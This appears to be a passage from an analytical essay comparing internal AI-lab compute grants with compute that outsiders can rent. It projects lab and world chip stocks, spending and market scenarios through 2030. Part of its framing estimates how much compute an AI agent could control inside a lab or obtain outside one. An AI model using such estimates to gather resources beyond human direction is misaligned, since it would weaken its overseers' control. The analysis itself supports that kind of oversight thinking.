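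When the recipient is an AI agent, control over the chips matters more than how long the grant lasts. OpenAI says its systems have reached the level of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision. People still set the priorities, so an agent working on a 10,000-chip project can't use those chips as it likes.

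A company that rents 417 H100s could let an agent decide every experiment without a research committee's approval. If the comparison covers only compute that an agent can direct without asking anyone, the outsider may well have more today. But a lab could quickly remove that advantage by relaxing its rules, whereas the outsider would need 20 times the money to match the grant.

### Tokens and experimental GPUs

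A chip counts the same in H100e whether it serves a finished model or trains a new one. Outsiders buy inference and training compute separately, and the API price of a lab's tokens includes the lab's profit.

Outsiders who buy tokens from OpenAI also pay its margin, which raises the ratio for inference. Running the 1% grant's 8,700 H100e for a year would cost OpenAI about $130 million at $1.70 per H100e-hour. At a 70% margin, the tokens from those chips would sell for about $430 million, or 43 times the outsider's $10 million. At 85%, the ratio would be 86. OpenAI's margin isn't public. The outsider could avoid paying it by running an open-weight model on rented chips, but that model would probably be weaker.

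Outsiders also have to pay for tokens and GPUs from the same budget. The Next Web calculates that the 100 coding agents of OpenAI engineer Peter Steinberger cost about $13,000 each in one month, or $3,000 with an optimized setup. For a year, $10 million would pay for 64 agents at the higher cost or almost 280 at the lower one, with nothing left for experiments. An outsider who splits the money evenly between agents and GPUs gets 32 agents at the higher cost and about 208 H100s. The 1% grant is then 42 times larger in experimental compute, if the lab pays for its agents' tokens separately.

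The GPU ratio of 21 matters for research that needs large training runs, where more tokens can only partly make up for having fewer GPUs. It is mostly irrelevant for work that needs few experiments, such as writing software or proofs, because even a small company can match a typical lab researcher's token budget.

### How small and how large the ratio could be

The ratio is smallest when rich outsiders are compared with ordinary projects inside a lab. The average OpenAI project had 2,900 H100e at the end of 2025, or about 1,500 outside the main bets if those took half of the pool. AuroraGPT's award was worth 1,750 H100e for a year, Sarvam AI's grant from the Indian government was worth about 2,050, and the Shanghai startup INF Tech arranged to use about 5,800. The ratio of an ordinary internal project's compute to that of these outsiders is about 1 or less. Jane Street and Reflection AI could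 each run 15 or more such projects.

This argument holds up well for companies that can spend $40 million or more a year, but few outsiders can, and the ones that do are mostly the largest of their kind.

The ratio is far larger between typical researchers on both sides. OpenAI averaged about 1,700 H100e per researcher, while a typical academic in the 2024 survey could use about four GPUs, which gives a ratio of about 425. It would be higher if some of the academics' GPUs were slower than an H100. The survey was small, and half of OpenAI's figure may belong to flagship projects that no individual controls. Excluding those projects would still leave a ratio of more than 200.

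A deliberate grant could be even larger. Ten percent of OpenAI's research pool was 87,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and, by extrapolation, would be about 200,000 in late 2026, more than the central estimate for the entire uncommitted pool a year earlier. Leaders could assign it without asking a bank, cloud company or landlord. There is no public sign that any lab has given an AI system sole control of that much compute, and a strong reason not to is that it would take compute from the lab's other projects.

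The large ratio is the better guide to how much an AI agent could gain from a lab's grant. An agent seeking compute outside the lab would have no audited accounts or billions in funding to show a provider, so it would be closer to a new cloud customer than to Jane Street. Even assuming it could get $10 million of compute would be generous.

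## Growth to 2030: lab clusters and the open market

A grant of 1% of OpenAI's research compute was about 21 times as much compute as $10 million could rent at the end of 2025, and perhaps 48 times as much by late 2026. Whether the ratio keeps rising depends on how fast the labs add compute compared with everyone else, and on how much of everyone else's compute is available to rent.

### Current growth rates

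Analysts quote growth rates from 1.7× to 4× a year for what sounds like the same buildout, because they are measuring different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | about 4× | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | about 3× | Reported in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's power capacity | about 3× | 2023–2025 |
| OpenAI's stock of H100e | about 4× | 2023–2025 |
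| World stock of H100e | about 3× | 2025 |
| H100e sold worldwide each quarter | about 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | about 1.7× | 2025, with similar plans for 2026 |

A lab's compute usually grows faster than its spending because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. A lab that triples its spending in a year would therefore normally get about 3.9 times as much compute, close to the 4× growth OpenAI achieved through 2025. Rental prices rose in 2026, so the same growth in spending bought less compute.

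The world growth rates for the stock and for sales are easier to reconcile. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, chipmakers sold about 13 million that year. If sales grew 2.5× in 2026, they would reach 33 million and the stock would grow 2.7×, to 53 million. Another year of 2.5× sales growth would take the stock to 137 million, a 2.6× increase. The stock's growth rate falls toward that of sales, so 2.5× is the better guide to the next few years.

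Even that may be too high. Sales grew about 6× in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, though the evidence isn't statistically significant. The slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by July 2026.

### The share model

If the labs' compute grows faster than the world's, their share of the total rises by the same proportion every year:

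share after t years = starting share × (labs' growth ÷ world's growth)^t

In Epoch AI's illustration from May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's running compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 years and about 80%. The table shows the same calculation with the newer rates and with the five labs' combined share of 38% at the end of 2025.

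| Labs | Starting share | Labs' growth | World's growth | Years to double | Share after five years | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 84% | 5.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | over 100% | 3.4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 50% | 8.8 |
| All five labs | 38% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | over 100% | 3.4 |
| All five labs | 38% | 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 95% | 5.3 |

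The result is very sensitive to the assumed growth rates. Slowing the world's growth from 3× to 2.5× makes the date when the projection becomes impossible more than two years earlier, and slowing the labs to 3× as well makes it more than five years later. The rows for all five labs are the least reliable, because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how fast their AI labs' compute is growing, and SpaceXAI is renting out much of what it builds.

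The model has to fail at some point, because no group can hold more than all the world's compute, but its results start to look strange well before then. In Epoch AI's example, the compute outside the two labs grows 2.75× in the first year but only about 1.3× in the fifth, because the labs take nearly all the compute that chipmakers add. Advertisers, cloud customers and smaller developers would have to accept that slower growth or be outbid every time.

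It is more realistic to assume a growth rate for everyone else's compute than for the world total. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while everyone else triples theirs, the two labs have 51% of the world total after five years, and their share never reaches 100%. If the two labs' compute grows 3× a year and everyone else's grows 2.5×, they have 38% after five years. At the same growth rates, all five labs together have 72% and 60%.

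That version requires growth in the world total to speed up, from 3.2× in the first year to 3.4× in the fifth, while chip sales have grown about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs have used up their room to grow, keeping their compute growing 4× a year would require AI capital spending to more than double annually. Spending might be $1 trillion in 2027, and even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of what the world economy now produces. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

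So the labs' growth will probably slow before 2030, whatever happens to their share. AI progress could still continue, because a lab with a constant budget accumulates chips for several years and the chips keep improving.

### Plans and commitments

OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example, which would mean growing 2.5× a year from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At Blackwell's 1,210 H100e per megawatt, 12 gigawatts would be about 15 million H100e, or about 24 million at the denser rate that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE. If chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year and chips take a quarter to install, about 108 million H100e would be running worldwide by then. OpenAI's share would be 13% to 22%, up from 11% on the same basis at the end of 2025.

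OpenAI's dollar target implies much slower growth after that. In its July presentation, the company targets $856 billion in compute spending through 2030. Subtracting the $50 billion planned for 2026 leaves about $806 billion for 2027 through 2030. If spending grows at a constant rate, it would rise only 1.64× a year and reach about $365 billion in 2030. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.1× a year. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, uses a lower total of $750 billion, which would make the slowdown sharper.

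Anthropic's reported compute commitments have risen quickly. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble to meet unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, reported nearly the same total, spread across six partners over a decade, and noted that Anthropic largely can't cancel the deals. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That figure covers all purchase and lease obligations, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

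| Period | Anthropic's commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026–September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027–December 2030 | about $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031–2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate kept growing 4× a year, it would pass $600 billion within two years. The contracts signed so far cover less than a fifth of that, which is enough for rapid growth but not for the current trend to continue, though Anthropic will presumably sign more.

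Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Payments start only when the cloud company delivers the capacity, so a late data center delays both the chips and the payments.

Like CoreWeave's backlog, these contracts reduce the uncommitted pool years before the chips exist.

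### What could slow the buildout

**Packaging and memory.** An AI chip is a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single module, and joining them is called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited chip output in 2025. Manufacturers have since been able to expand. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 chips in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, and the rest of the gain came from more powerful chips.

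Chip sales almost certainly can't keep growing 2.5× a year until 2030, because the chips would need too much power. AI data centers already draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's fleet provided about 890 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025, and its efficiency had improved by about a third a year. If that continues, chips will provide about 3,800 H100e per megawatt in 2030. At the current growth rate in sales, the stock would reach about 2.2 billion H100e, and the computing equipment alone would need about 570 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the United States. A stock of 500 million H100e would need about 130 gigawatts, which would be hard to supply in time but isn't absurd.

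In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to fund any further growth in spending from savings, new shares or borrowing. The labs depend on borrowing too. Epoch AI reports that the companies behind Anthropic's $34.5 billion TPU loan intend it as the first deal in a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. If each gigawatt took as much debt as in the first deal, the platform would need to borrow about $700 billion.

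Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders had backed Anthropic when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. AI shares fell in the autumn, but Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. That would cover its commitments for more than a year. Lenders might still become more cautious about the smaller companies that build the data centers.

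**Revenue.** Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes fixed bills while its customers can leave at any time. Rijo reports that its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized. The $70.7 billion it owes for compute over the following 12 months is slightly more, so Anthropic needs to keep growing to cover its compute from sales. Its recent growth makes this look manageable. In August, Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

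Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described planning for roughly the 10th percentile of possible demand, so that the company can pay for its commitments even if growth is slower than expected. But it made at least some of them after its unusually fast growth in early 2026, and a 10th-percentile forecast made then could still prove too optimistic.

Revenue seems the most likely of these limits to cause a sudden change. Shortages of power or memory delay new capacity and make existing chips more valuable, but a revenue shortfall could put chips already running back on the market.

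### Checking two forecasts from April 2025

Forecasters have tended to underestimate the buildout slightly. The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, put the world's stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected about 100 million by December 2027, growth of roughly 2.25× a year. At that rate, the stock would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million.

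If the stock tripled in 2025, it was closer to 9 million in March, so the forecast started a little too high and grew too slowly. These errors partly canceled. Sales growing 2.5× a year would take the stock past 100 million in the summer or autumn of 2027, a few months earlier than forecast. The forecast also had the leading AI company holding 15% to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI's plan implies 13% to 22% of running compute, so that part is still on track, although OpenAI hasn't built most of the capacity yet.

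*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published the same month, extrapolated the growth of single machines rather than the world's stock. The performance of the leading system had been doubling every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site of about 80,000 H100e held it. That is faster, though the two series measure slightly different things. Large sites matter to outsiders mainly because a lab can use one for a single enormous job, and no rental market offers anything similar.

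Neither comparison says much about 2030, since both cover less than two years of an exceptionally strong market.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The size of the uncommitted pool depends on how much compute is outside the five labs and what fraction of it is for rent without a contract. At the end of 2025, that fraction was between 0.5% and 10%, with a central estimate of about 2%. The scenarios below apply the low, central and high fractions to three versions of the market.

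The scenarios other than the bust assume a world stock of 500 million H100e at the end of 2030, which means average growth of about 2× a year. AI capital spending would need to rise only from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion in 2030, because each dollar will buy more. The bust scenario assumes 200 million, the stock that would result if spending fell to about $0.4 trillion by 2030.

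In each scenario, OpenAI keeps its 2025 share of the five labs' compute (28%) and uses half of it for R&D. In the middle scenario, the open-market price falls with the cost of chips, from $2.74 to $0.96 per H100e-hour. The final price is twice as high in the first scenario, where the labs outbid everyone else, and half as high in the bust scenario.

| | Labs absorb the supply | Others keep pace | Financing bust |
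|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (H100e) | 500 million | 500 million | 200 million |
| Five labs' share | 85% | 40% | 30% |
| Uncommitted fraction of the rest | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Uncommitted pool (H100e) | 0.4 million | 6 million | 14 million |
| 1% grant at OpenAI (H100e) | 605,000 | 285,000 | 85,000 |
| Price per H100e-hour | $1.92 | $0.96 | $0.48 |
| H100e that $10 million a year rents | 595 | 1,190 | 2,380 |
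| Grant ÷ purchase | about 1,000 | about 240 | about 36 |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and the results are only good for comparing the scenarios.

**Labs absorb the supply.** In this scenario the labs' compute grows about 2.3× a year and everyone else's about 1.5×. The pool is still twice as large as at the end of 2025, but smaller than a single 1% grant. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-notice compute in the third quarter of 2026 is an early example of how this could happen. When a lab underestimates its needs, it buys the flexible capacity that smaller customers depend on. But the labs would have to spend more than they now plan. OpenAI would have about 121 million H100e. Even if its rate fell from $1.70 per H100e-hour in 2025 to $0.46, that would cost almost $490 billion a year, a third more than the $365 billion implied by its target.

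**Others keep pace.** Businesses running open-weight models, governments and ordinary cloud customers could buy chips as fast as the labs do. OpenAI's own target fits this scenario best, because its compute would grow 2.1× a year after 2026, only slightly faster than the world's. The pool would grow to about 35 times its size at the end of 2025, so an outsider should easily find a few hundred chips. The ratio would still rise from 48 to 240, because OpenAI's fleet would grow about 14-fold from its extrapolated size in late 2026 while the price of compute would fall by a factor of less than three. To keep the ratio at 48, an outsider would have to increase its budget from $10 million to about $50 million a year, compared with about $210 million in the first scenario.

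In a financing bust, the labs' revenue would stall and lenders would stop funding new sites. The labs would still owe money under their take-or-pay contracts, so they would first try to sublet chips they didn't need. If a lab stopped paying, the owners and lenders would have to find new customers. Broadcom, for example, could take over Anthropic's TPU lease or arrange to sell the racks. Some contracts could end sooner. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini, but either side can leave the Colossus 1 agreement with 90 days' notice.

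In a bust, the ratio would be about 36, below its level in late 2026 but still above the 21 of late 2025, because even a struggling OpenAI would have several times its current fleet. Startups that rely on the same investors as the labs could lose their funding just as chips became cheap, while universities and governments with fixed budgets would get twice as many chips for their money as in the middle scenario. The cloud companies might keep the released chips for their own products, and then much less than 14 million H100e would reach the open market.

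OpenAI's spending target, Anthropic's contracts and the limits on electrical power make the middle scenario look more likely than the first for the world as a whole. Anyone trying to rent a large connected cluster could still face something like the first scenario, because the labs are signing for the largest new sites years before they open. The probability of a bust is much harder to judge, because the labs' commitments run for up to 20 years and nobody has more than a few years of evidence on what their customers will pay.
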